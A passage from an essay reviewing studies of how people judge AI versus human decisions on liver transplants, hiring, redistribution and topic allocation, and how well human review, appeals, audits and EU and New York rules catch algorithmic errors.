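In triage, the sorting of patients by who should get treatment first, someone has to lose even when nobody makes a mistake. If three patients need a liver and only one is available, two go without. A wrongful benefit debt, by contrast, is a mistake that an official can cancel after noticing it. The patients who go without may also have done nothing wrong, unlike Choi and Chao's speeding driver.

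Believing that a machine is impartial might help patients accept being denied a scarce treatment. They can't blame the denial on their own conduct, so they may care more about how the choice was made, and nobody suspects a program of helping a friend. But a patient who may die without a ventilator might not care how neutral the procedure was. Researchers have hardly tested which of these is right. Many allocation experiments ask people to choose a procedure before they know the result, and the experiments discussed below that include losers don't vary how much they lose.

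### How a liver score ranks patients

The UK introduced its National Liver Offering Scheme in 2018. Before that, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, livers from deceased donors went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and within each centre to patients by estimated need. Now most patients compete on a national list, and their order depends on a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, defines the score as the difference between two estimates:

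score = five-year survival with this donor's liver − five-year survival on the waiting list

The estimates come from two statistical models fitted to the records of past patients. The NHS Blood and Transplant data on each patient include age, blood test results and whether the patient needs treatment to replace kidney function. For patients with liver cancer, they also include the size and number of tumours. The estimate of survival with the liver also depends on the donor, so a patient's score can change from one liver to the next.

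Here is an invented example, which measures survival as the average number of years a patient would live.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, on the waiting list | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Years alive out of the next five, with this liver | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Score | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Years gained over a whole lifetime | 30 | 10 |

The 65-year-old gets the liver because the score doesn't count any year after the fifth, which removes most of a young patient's advantage. If the score covered whole lifetimes, the 30-year-old would get the liver, because the transplant would give them three times as many extra years.

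Five years may be a sensible limit, since predictions for the distant future are less reliable. But survival data can't determine whether to count five years or thirty, or whether to prioritise patients by expected benefit rather than time spent waiting. These are choices about whom to favour, which people made before the computer ranked any patients.

The choices have large effects. Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, found that the score redirected livers from younger to older patients, evened out death rates across ages, and reduced short-term deaths on the waiting list. In 2023, agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60. One could call this discrimination against the young or the correction of an unequal risk of dying.

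*National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced*, written for patients by the liver disease charity PSC Support, describes the scheme as matching livers to patients "in a more in-depth way". That is accurate, but a patient could conclude from it that the change was purely technical. The score does not favour particular individuals, and a young patient who knew only that might see nothing to contest.

### Impartial, but not preferred

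People seem to think AI would share things out more impartially than a human would. Marius Claudy, Karl Aquino and Maja Graso tested this in three studies published in 2022. In the first, about 120 people imagined applying to two companies, one where an experienced HR manager would decide and one where an AI program would. On a slider from −10 (the human would be more impartial) to +10 (the AI would), the average answer was +4.2, but 77% wanted the human to decide about them.

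One reason is that participants also thought the human would give them a better chance of getting the job. One participant wrote that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". An applicant who hopes to charm the interviewer wants the interviewer to be partial to them. Among the minority who chose the AI, 93% said they did so because it would be less biased.

In the second study, 369 people chose between an AI and a human for decisions about a job application, a layoff, a university place and a loan. They read that the AI "shows no preferences for demographic characteristics" and that the human was biased towards people of a certain race, gender, age or class.

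| The human's bias would | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Help the participant | 63% | 37% |
| Help or harm, the participant couldn't tell | 37% | 63% |
| Harm the participant | 19% | 81% |

Most people who stood to gain from the bias chose the biased human. The choices of people who didn't know whom the bias would favor are the best evidence that impartiality has some appeal of its own, although these people may just have disliked the risk. The direction of the bias affected people's choices about as much for a layoff as for a job offer or a loan.

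The third study suggested bias indirectly. Participants imagined being a shop manager who was either respected or looked down on in their profession, and then chose whether a human or an AI would interview them for a better post. Among those with low status, 41% chose the AI, compared with 19% of those with high status. Expecting contempt therefore about doubled support for the AI, but most people in both groups still chose a human.

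These studies show that people can believe in a machine's impartiality without wanting it, and that the belief matters most to those who expect a human to treat them badly. They don't show how people would react to a loss. In the second study, Claudy and colleagues told participants that the AI was unbiased, so the result depends on people believing a description that may not fit a real system.

A much weaker cue than a known bigot may be enough to make AI look better. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey by Florian Stoeckel and colleagues of about 11,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents estimated how likely they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring from AI and from human recruiters. Half answered about the AI first, and the other half answered about the humans first.

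People worried less about the AI if they had just thought about human recruiters, and more about human recruiters if they had just thought about the AI. Nobody had anything to compare with when they answered their first question, so the comparison itself seems to have helped the AI in both groups. Choi and Chao's reminder that an AI can learn managers' biases had the opposite effect. Neither change in opinion came from how well or badly a system had treated people.

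Stoeckel warns that promoters of AI could win support by emphasizing human failings without showing that their system is fair. The press release omits the size of the shift, and people who worry less about discrimination would not necessarily accept a rejection.

### Choosing the algorithm and liking it less

In an experiment with real earnings, most people preferred an algorithm to a human for redistributing those earnings, though apparently not because of its impartiality. Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, recruited 212 people, nearly all students, through a laboratory in Hamburg. Participants earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (a puzzle from an intelligence test). They then learned their own and a partner's earnings, and each chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens between them. If they disagreed,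 the decision-maker was chosen at random.

The human was another participant, who was paid a flat fee and told to be fair. The algorithm was based on a survey that asked 506 people what a fair division would be, and it chose each division with a probability equal to the share of respondents who had chosen it. For example, if one partner had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76% of respondents left the tokens alone, so the algorithm did the same 76% of the time.

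To create a possible source of bias, Chugunova and Luhan asked everyone which of two paintings they preferred. Earlier research found that even a trivial shared preference can lead people to favour their own group. In one version, nobody learned anyone else's preference. In the other, the partners and the human decision-maker knew one another's preferences, so each partner could see whether the decision-maker might be biased for or against them.

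| What the player knew | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| No information about paintings | 63.3% |
| Human shares only the player's taste | 63.4% |
| Human has no reason to favour either | 63.5% |
| Human shares only the partner's taste | 64.6% |

Players chose the algorithm hardly more often when the human might side against them, which suggests that impartiality was not what drew them to it. They had noticed the paintings, because in one analysis those who knew about them rated the eventual decisions about a third of a point less fair. But a taste in paintings is a weak reason to expect favouritism, and the human decision-makers showed no sign of it. Claudy and colleagues' participants faced a human with openly declared preferences about race, gender, age or class, so the two results are compatible.

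Beliefs about bias may also have mattered a little. Players who thought humans could easily make unbiased decisions chose the human slightly more often, though this result fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Players who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent also chose the human slightly more often. They may have expected a person to recognise that they deserved more.

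After the redistribution, players rated each decision's fairness and their own satisfaction with it on seven-point scales. Human decisions scored about a quarter of a point higher on both, after adjusting for tokens gained or lost. Getting the decision-maker they had chosen made no difference to players' ratings. As in the fines experiment, what people say they prefer beforehand seems to be a poor guide to how they will feel about the result.

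The algorithm also made more decisions that followed no recognisable principle of fairness, 13% against the humans' 3%, because it drew a separate probability for each type of token. Players tolerated principles they didn't share, but they rated unprincipled decisions 1.4 points less fair, whoever made them. The quarter-point gap remains after Chugunova and Luhan adjust for this.

An extra analysis in the appendix tests the claim about harsh decisions more directly by comparing players who lost tokens with those who didn't. Among players who lost nothing overall, satisfaction was 0.37 points higher with the human. Among those who lost tokens, the human had no advantage (−0.06). This matches the "shrinking dislike" pattern from the invented warehouse figures, in which bad news removes the machine's disadvantage but doesn't give it an advantage. The change is only weakly significant for satisfaction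 and not significant for fairness. In a larger analysis that adds players who had no choice of decision-maker, the change is no longer distinguishable from zero. I would not rely on it much, but it is the closest this experiment comes to supporting the claim.

### When the outcome swamps everything else

Students at a German university reacted to the outcome, not to who had decided it. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues studied 329 students in 39 real courses who were being assigned topics for presentations or projects. The students ranked the topics online. In some courses the lecturer said an AI would assign them, and in others the lecturer claimed to be doing it personally. The same matching program assigned the topics in every course. Lecturers who were supposedly deciding themselves paused for two or three minutes to make it believable.

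The label made no detectable difference to how fair students found the process, how much they trusted it, or how satisfied or outraged they felt. Esch and colleagues used a Bayesian analysis, which can support the absence of an effect as well as its presence. For overall fairness, the data were about five times more likely if the decision-maker had no effect than if it had one. They were about eleven times more likely if the decision-maker's effect did not depend on how favourable the outcome was than if it did. This is direct evidence against the interaction that the claim requires.

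By contrast, how favourable students found their topic was strongly associated with every judgement they made. Their judgements may partly explain this association, because students rated their own topics after the allocation, and those who resented the process might have given lower ratings. Telling students in some courses that the procedure was fair also made no difference, so an assurance of fairness alone doesn't seem to produce a fair process effect.

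This is a better test than most because the students got a real result and didn't know they were in an experiment until afterwards. But the worst possible outcome was a dull presentation. Esch and colleagues suggest testing whether the decision-maker matters when outcomes are very unfavourable.

### Kidneys and ventilators

In *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) asked 478 North Americans to imagine being the patient in two or three short scenarios each. Some scenarios concerned a diagnosis. In the others, a health professional or an "AI healthcare app" gave or denied the patient a kidney or ventilator. The table shows how far the AI's average rating fell below the human's.

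| AI's rating minus the human's | Patient gets the resource | Patient doesn't get it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1 to 5) | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Respectful treatment (1 to 5) | −0.18 | −0.26 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | −0.49 | −0.53 |
| Appropriate decision-maker (1 to 7) | −0.64 | −0.95 |

All four figures in the last column are slightly further from zero than those beside them. If people took a loss better from a machine, they would be closer to zero, or positive. Judging by the standard errors, chance could easily produce changes this small, so they don't show that a loss makes people like the AI less either. Participants also found the AI more dehumanising than the human. That gap narrowed a little when they lost, but chance could explain this too.

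Satisfaction dropped by about 0.8 points when the patient did not get the organ, whether a person or an app had decided. Ratings of respectful treatment followed a similar pattern, depending more on who decided in the diagnosis scenarios and more on the outcome in the allocation scenarios. This agrees with the course-topic experiment, although that experiment was about presentations rather than organs.

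In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues surveyed 800 people in the UK and asked how impartial computer programs seemed, which Formosa and colleagues didn't ask about the app. Participants thought programs were more capable than healthcare staff of ranking patients without bias and without mistakes, yet they rated it more permissible for staff to decide (3.95 versus 2.93). Participants who rated a program as less biased were no more willing to let it decide. They were more willing if they thought it could communicate, adapt and grasp the details of a case.

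Impartiality mattered more to participants when they saw it certified. In a later study, 300 people judged imaginary referral centres that an independent panel had rated from one to five stars on each quality. Freedom from error influenced them most, followed by freedom from bias, ahead of communication and compassion. They judged a program with four or five stars for being unbiased, and average ratings otherwise, to be at least as suitable as average human staff. Evidence that a particular machine is neutral may therefore increase acceptance more than a general belief that machines are, though real patients rarely see such evidence.

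Attitudes to using AI to allocate livers look more favourable. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant* reports a pilot survey of 172 people in the UK, 69% of whom found this use acceptable. They expected AI to be more consistent and less biased than humans, and rated accuracy, impartiality and consistency above empathy, although they worried about dehumanising healthcare. They answered as members of the public and possible donors, rather than as patients who had just learned that a liver had gone to somebody else.

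None of these studies varies the severity of the loss. Formosa and colleagues come closest, with one case about kidneys and one about ventilators. A patient without a kidney can often stay on dialysis, while a patient without a ventilator may die within hours, but they analysed the two cases together. There seems to be no comparable experiment on vaccines. So we don't know whether an AI's ranking becomes easier or harder to accept as the loss grows from a longer wait to a likely death. We also don't know whether it matters if the loss falls on the participant, their child, or a stranger much older or younger than the participant. An experiment could cross the size of the loss and who bears it with a human or AI decision-maker, measure perceived impartiality, and ask whether people would demand a second opinion.

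### After unfair treatment by an AI

Unfair treatment by a machine may also affect what people do about unfairness elsewhere. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024, Cognition) reports four experiments built on two games. In the first game, an AI or a human gave the participant an unfair share of money or tasks, which the participant had to accept. In the second, the participant decided how to divide rewards and could give up some of their own reward to punish a human player who had acted selfishly.

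| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair human | Punished after an unfair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 18.7% | 11.7% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 87.7% | 77.8% |
| 2b, a year after it | 521 | 84.4% | 74.2% |
| 3 | 1,004 | 77.4% | 64.0% |

In every experiment, fewer people punished the selfish player if an AI had treated them unfairly earlier. The gap ranged from 7 to 13 percentage points. It was widest in Experiment 3, where the first game was about time, the second was about money, and choices in the second had real consequences. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to matter much, since the gap was almost the same before and after ChatGPT's release.

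Punishment was far more common in the later experiments than in the first because the later ones added a player who had behaved fairly, and punishing the selfish player also rewarded the fair one. This makes the later results a little harder to interpret, since people who had encountered the unfair AI may have been less keen to punish selfishness, less keen to reward fairness, or less willing to give up money for anyone.

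Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to blame. Participants blamed the AI less than the human for the unfair share, and those who assigned less blame had less desire to punish injustice. This fits the lower outrage at AeonTech's biased algorithm, and goes further by linking the milder reaction to behaviour that required people to give something up. But the study compares only an unfair AI with an unfair human, so we can't tell whether the AI left people indifferent or the human left them angry and looking for someone to punish.

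In The Next Web's *Unfair decisions by AI could make us indifferent to bad behaviour* (2024), three of the researchers suggest that after an AI unfairly gives someone a bad shift, that person might become less likely to report a colleague's misconduct. If so, an organisation's software could also weaken scrutiny of its managers. The experiments don't show that people let the AI's own decision stand, because the first game gave them no way to challenge it. They also didn't vary how unfair the first game was, and a harsher share might have left people more indifferent or finally made them angry at the machine.

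## Human review: what it restores and what it catches

Lawmakers and employers usually respond to worries about automated decisions by adding human oversight, which lets a person check, correct or override them. Suppose an HR officer at the warehouse has to approve every dismissal the algorithm proposes. Workers may find the dismissals fairer because a person was involved, and the officer may notice that the algorithm has counted hospital appointments as unexplained absences. But workers could feel reassured even if the officer notices nothing, because they can't tell from the dismissal letter whether the officer spent an hour on the file or ten seconds. Surveys showing that people like human review are therefore not evidence that it catches mistakes.

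### What a reviewer does for perceived fairness

The best survey evidence comes from *Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022), which analysed answers from 3,930 members of a panel drawn at random from the German population. Each respondent read four short descriptions of decisions, one each in a bank, a company, a prison and an employment agency. In some versions a computer program decided alone. In others an employee decided, with either a recommendation or only information from the program.

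Respondents thought a software recommendation followed by a human decision was about as fair as a mainly human decision, and fairer than a decision by the software alone. In the bank case, they rated this combination highest. Every version used software to some degree, so the survey can't show how any of them would compare with a person deciding unaided.

Relative to the human, the program on its own did worst in the company and the prison. Kern and colleagues suspect that people want a human more when the stakes are high, which would count against the claim about harsh decisions. But they didn't measure how severe people thought each decision was, and their prison vignettes concerned early release because they considered a punitive version too problematic to show respondents. Elsewhere, they compared punitive decisions with helpful ones, such as dismissing someone in a probation period versus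 hiring someone. Respondents found the punitive ones less fair in the company and the employment agency. But their main analysis didn't test whether the program's disadvantage was larger or smaller for punitive decisions, which is the interaction relevant to the claim.

In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) tested whether people care how much work a human reviewer does. They recruited 1,598 Americans online, and each read three stories, about police choosing a small area in which to body-search everyone, a school board selecting applicants, and an immigration authority deciding where refugees should live. The official's role varied between participants but was the same in all three stories that a participant read.

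| Who assesses the case and decides | Fairness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Official sees the algorithm's assessment and always makes their own | 5.20 |
| Official alone | 4.89 |
| Official usually relies on the algorithm and only sometimes makes their own assessment | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone, and nobody can override it | 4.64 |

People clearly preferred an official who always analysed the case to one who usually relied on the algorithm without doing so. But the second official still scored about as well as one working without an algorithm, closing about four-fifths of the gap between the algorithm alone and a purely human decision.

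These participants also knew from the story how often the official looked at the case. Someone who receives a real decision usually has to rely on the organisation's own description. An organisation that approves nearly everything automatically could mention "human review" and get the higher rating that people give to thorough review.

Thorough review appeals to people partly because they expect it to be more accurate. When Hermstrüwer and Langenbach adjusted for perceived accuracy, much of its lead over the official working alone disappeared. The algorithm's disadvantage did not shrink. People expected the official and the algorithm, each working alone, to be about equally accurate, so they had some other objection to leaving the decision entirely to a machine.

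Participants didn't know how any case turned out, so the experiment didn't directly test whether people accept bad news. The policing scenario is still suggestive, because people thought less of human decisions there than in the other two scenarios. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also describe two earlier studies that fit the claim about machines better than most of the evidence on courts does. In one, by Theo Araujo and colleagues, people thought algorithms were fairer than humans when the consequences were severe, such as a criminal charge rather than a parking fine. In the other, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a traffic officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local police employed few Black officers. Both comparisons change more than severity or bias, but the second agrees with Claudy and colleagues' results on people who expect a human to treat them badly.

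### Whether reviewers catch a bad recommendation

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a discriminatory system. In Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the experiment has three stages:

1. In Italy and Germany, 528 people did sums for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. They became the "applicants" for jobs and credit.
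2. The researchers trained models to predict how well each applicant had done. A "fair" model used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and came to favour men strongly and Germans somewhat.
3. Then 1,411 professionals from HR and banking chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some saw the fair model's grades and some saw the generic model's. They earned more if the applicant they picked had performed well.

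The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. They didn't follow either very closely. When a model rated one applicant two grades higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice still changed whom they favoured. Professionals who decided alone preferred women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and those who used the discriminatory model discriminated against women. The fair model did not remove their bias over nationality.

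Misplaced faith in the model's neutrality can't easily explain this, because Gaudeul and colleagues had told those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals also overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the overall pattern as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias, so a reviewer's scepticism about a system does not guarantee fairer results.

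The generic model predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one, and most professionals would have earned more by following whichever model they had. Rejecting the discriminatory advice could therefore reduce their earnings, so the experiment tests their willingness to put fairness first as much as their ability to spot a problem. Real reviewers face a similar conflict. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

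*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) studied errors that did not involve discrimination. Its 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high school pupils had ranked in a national maths test from a short profile of each. Participants chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the recommendation as it stood, and the other could adjust it first.

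| | No adjustment allowed | Adjustment allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in the predictions (0 to 100) | 41 | 48 |
| Average error (percentile ranks) | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Being able to intervene made people more willing to use the model and more confident in the result, but it also made the result worse by 0.6 percentile ranks. That loss is small, but a reviewer is supposed to reduce errors.

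The participants adjusted 63% of the recommendations, so they weren't just approving whatever they saw. But they chose poorly which ones to adjust. They changed only 60% of the least accurate quarter, compared with 64% of the more accurate recommendations, and they changed the least accurate ones by less (9.6 ranks against 11.3). They were as likely to adjust the model's recommendations as the other person's, but they changed the model's by slightly less, which is weak evidence of automation bias.

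The participants probably had no way of recognising when a recommendation was badly wrong, so it would be unfair to call them careless. These errors occurred when a pupil had scored far above or below what the profile would suggest, and the participants saw the same profile as the model and received no feedback. Similarly, an HR officer who sees only the attendance record can't tell that a worker's absences were for hospital appointments, but could find out by phoning the worker. The few bail judges who beat their risk tool also seem to have used information that the tool lacked.

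The timing of the machine's advice also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants accused of various crimes and received advice from a supposed AI system either before or after reaching their own judgement. Wrong advice distorted their judgements, particularly when it came first. In offices and courts, officials usually see the advice first too, because the score is already in the file when they open it.

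Human reviewers sometimes catch a system's mistakes. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine by researchers in the field, describes child welfare experts who corrected a system's wrong advice. In the researchers' own experiment, however, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had used it repeatedly. Expertise and access to the facts of a case may matter more than familiarity with the software.

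### Green's objection and the replies to it

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Green also argued that, because the policies suggest people can, they give agencies a false sense of security about adopting faulty systems and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when the systems cause harm. Review on request has the further drawback that the person harmed has to start it.

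Green would move the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The agency could then go ahead only if the public reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process. Under this rule, the warehouse's HR officer would count as a safeguard only after someone had tested how many wrongful dismissals such officers catch.

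Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable but thinks institutions can be designed with that in mind, as democracies are designed around distrust of politicians. He attributes failures to lack of competence and bad incentives, which call for different remedies. The Zurich students lacked the information to do better, and training would hardly have helped. The professionals in the discrimination experiment had a warning and a breakdown of the grades, but also a reason to follow the model. Laux's proposals include collective decisions, term limits for overseers, and holding them accountable for their decisions.

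Laux also separates people who can influence a decision before it takes effect from people who correct it afterwards. This distinction limits how far the evidence supports Green, because nearly all the experiments concern the first group, who see a recommendation and decide whether to follow it. Someone who hears an appeal starts with the complainant's account of what is wrong, and often with a document that the algorithm never had. Appeal officers probably catch more errors, although these experiments didn't test them.

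Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects it with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. A dismissed worker may value having someone who listens and has to answer for the decision, even if the decision stands. Procedural justice research supports this, although Lind, Kanfer and Earley's workload experiment shows that people can feel heard even when nothing they say will change the result. The argument applies only when oversight actually takes place, since a reviewer who rarely opens the file isn't listening to the worker.

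### When review waits for an appeal

In a hypothetical example, an organisation makes 10,000 adverse decisions in a year, of which 500 (5%) are wrong. It reviews a decision only if the person appeals, and it corrects 80% of the wrong decisions it reviews. It never overturns a correct decision, and people are equally likely to appeal whether the decision was right or wrong.

| | 40% appeal | 25% appeal |
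|---|---|---|
| Wrongly treated people who appeal | 200 | 125 |
| Errors corrected | 160 | 100 |
| Errors left standing | 340 | 400 |
| Corrections as a share of all decisions | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Corrections as a share of appeals | 4% | 4% |

If the share who appeal falls from 40% to 25%, 60 fewer people get their error corrected, even though the appeal officers work just as well and the system makes just as many mistakes in both columns. People could appeal less for many reasons, such as believing the machine is impartial, thinking it is pointless to argue with it, or having received a reassuring explanation of the kind that lowered the intention to appeal in the Dublin study. No experiment has yet shown a drop of this size in real appeals.

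The organisation would have trouble noticing this, because it learns of an error only when someone complains. It would see corrections fall from 160 to 100 and might conclude that the system had improved. If it then retrained the software on decisions that nobody overturned, the training data would label the other 400 errors as correct.

Dividing corrections by appeals doesn't solve the problem. In the table this figure stays at 4%, close to the true error rate of 5%, but only because I assumed that everyone is equally likely to appeal. Suppose instead that 40% of the wrongly treated appeal but only 10% of the others do. There would be 1,150 appeals and still 160 corrections, a success rate of about 14%. The success rate can therefore be 4% or 14% for the same number of mistakes, depending on who appeals.

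Adding a weak reviewer could even reduce the number of errors corrected. Suppose the organisation has an employee approve every decision in advance, and the employee catches 50 of the 500 errors. If mentioning this approval reduces appeals from 40% to 25%, the appeal officers will correct 90 of the remaining 450. That makes 140 corrections in total, fewer than the 160 from appeals without a reviewer. The employee would have to catch at least 75 errors, or 15%, to make up for the lost appeals. Nobody seems to have measured whether human approval discourages appeals, but it is plausible because human approval makes decisions seem fairer.

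An appeal can do more good than the table suggests if it exposes the cause of a mistake and not just the mistake itself. One worker's hospital letter could lead the warehouse to correct every similar case. But this only happens if the organisation looks for the cause, which the Australian department did not do when claimants won their Robodebt appeals.

### What the law asks for

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly consented to. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards depend on the person using them,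 so they share the weakness of any review that waits for an appeal.

The word "solely" creates another weakness. Laux points out that a system that recommends which students to admit falls outside the article if an employee makes the final decision. European data protection authorities have said that the employee's involvement must be meaningful rather than "a token gesture", but this is hard to check from outside. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to clarify when firms may automate decisions.

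Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is broader because it also covers systems used only for advice. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many of those used for hiring, dismissal, credit, welfare benefits and court rulings. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by interpreting or disregarding the output and stopping the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

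The AI Act names automation bias, and it is unusual for legislation to name a psychological bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act unevenly divides responsibility for dealing with this bias between the companies that provide systems and the organisations that use them. Awareness may not be enough either, since the HR and banking professionals knew that the generic model could lead them to discriminate, and its advice influenced them anyway.

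Article 14 doesn't yet apply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier. Most of these duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, including recruitment and benefits software, from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Act as a whole takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

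Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers who rely heavily on automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The law's main advantage over Article 22 is that nobody has to complain first. But it doesn't cover dismissals or require a human to review any decision. It also doesn't require the audit to measure how many suitable candidates the tool rejects, so a tool that wrongly rejected equal shares of every group could pass.

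Wang and colleagues' research on job seekers suggests that an employer who wants applicants' approval has more reason to pay for a human reviewer than for an audit, even though the audit might reveal more about the system.

### Checks that don't depend on a complaint

In the illustration, the organisation could run a random audit, thoroughly investigating 400 of its 10,000 adverse decisions. If the true error rate is 5%, it should find about 20 errors, and its estimate of the rate would usually be within about two percentage points. That takes a tenth of the work of hearing 4,000 appeals. Very few people get their own case corrected this way, but the organisation learns how many errors it is missing, and perhaps what causes them. It would need a much larger sample to compare error rates between groups, such as disabled workers and others.

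Auditors who miss a fifth of the errors will report a true error rate of 5% as 4%. To miss fewer, they could reach their own conclusion before seeing the algorithm's, as the experiments on defendants suggest, and contact the person affected. The organisation could also include cases it already knows to be wrong and count how many the auditors catch, which would be a simple version of the compulsory oversight tests proposed in The Parliament Magazine. The practical evidence for audits is encouraging but comes from individual cases, such as Amsterdam's welfare pilot, rather than trials.

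**Automatic review of the most severe outcomes.** The warehouse could require a full review of every dismissal but leave suspensions to appeals. This would address the worry that people might contest severe decisions too rarely. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 decisions are dismissals and 25 of those are wrong. If a quarter of dismissed workers appeal and reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see, appeals would correct five of the 25, while automatic review would correct 20. Automatic review would require 500 full reviews a year, most of which would confirm the dismissal.

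The 80% figure is optimistic for a reviewer who sees only the file and the recommendation. The Zurich results suggest that such a reviewer might correct very little, so the money is better spent on conversations with workers than on a second sign-off. Gaudeul and colleagues add that someone should also check the overrides, because reviewers can introduce their own biases. Fewer, more thorough reviews are probably better than quick reviews of every case, though no study here compares the two.

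**Reasons with a route to appeal.** Giving reasons takes little extra work once the organisation has set up a process for it, but the Dublin study suggests that reasons may put people off appealing. That is useful if those people have weak cases but harmful if they have strong ones, so the organisation should give reasons that help people judge how strong their case is. "Our system assesses attendance consistently" doesn't help the warehouse worker do this. A list of the 12 dates counted as unexplained absences would let the worker see that six were hospital appointments.

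An organisation could test whether the reasons in its letter work by sending different versions at random and then investigating a sample of cases from each group, including people who didn't appeal. The cases need investigating because good reasons should raise appeals among people who were wrongly treated relative to everyone else, and a count of appeals doesn't distinguish between them.

An organisation already knows how many decisions it has overturned, so publishing its reversal rate takes almost no extra work, and doing so could have helped Robodebt claimants. But the rate alone can easily mislead. In the illustration, the same number of errors gave rates of both 4% and 14%. A low rate also looks good, which gives the organisation a reason to make appeals harder or to settle strong cases before they count as reversals. Publishing the numbers of decisions, appeals and reversals together,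 broken down by severity, would make this harder to hide. Readers would still need the error rate from a random audit to know whether few reversals meant few mistakes or few complaints.
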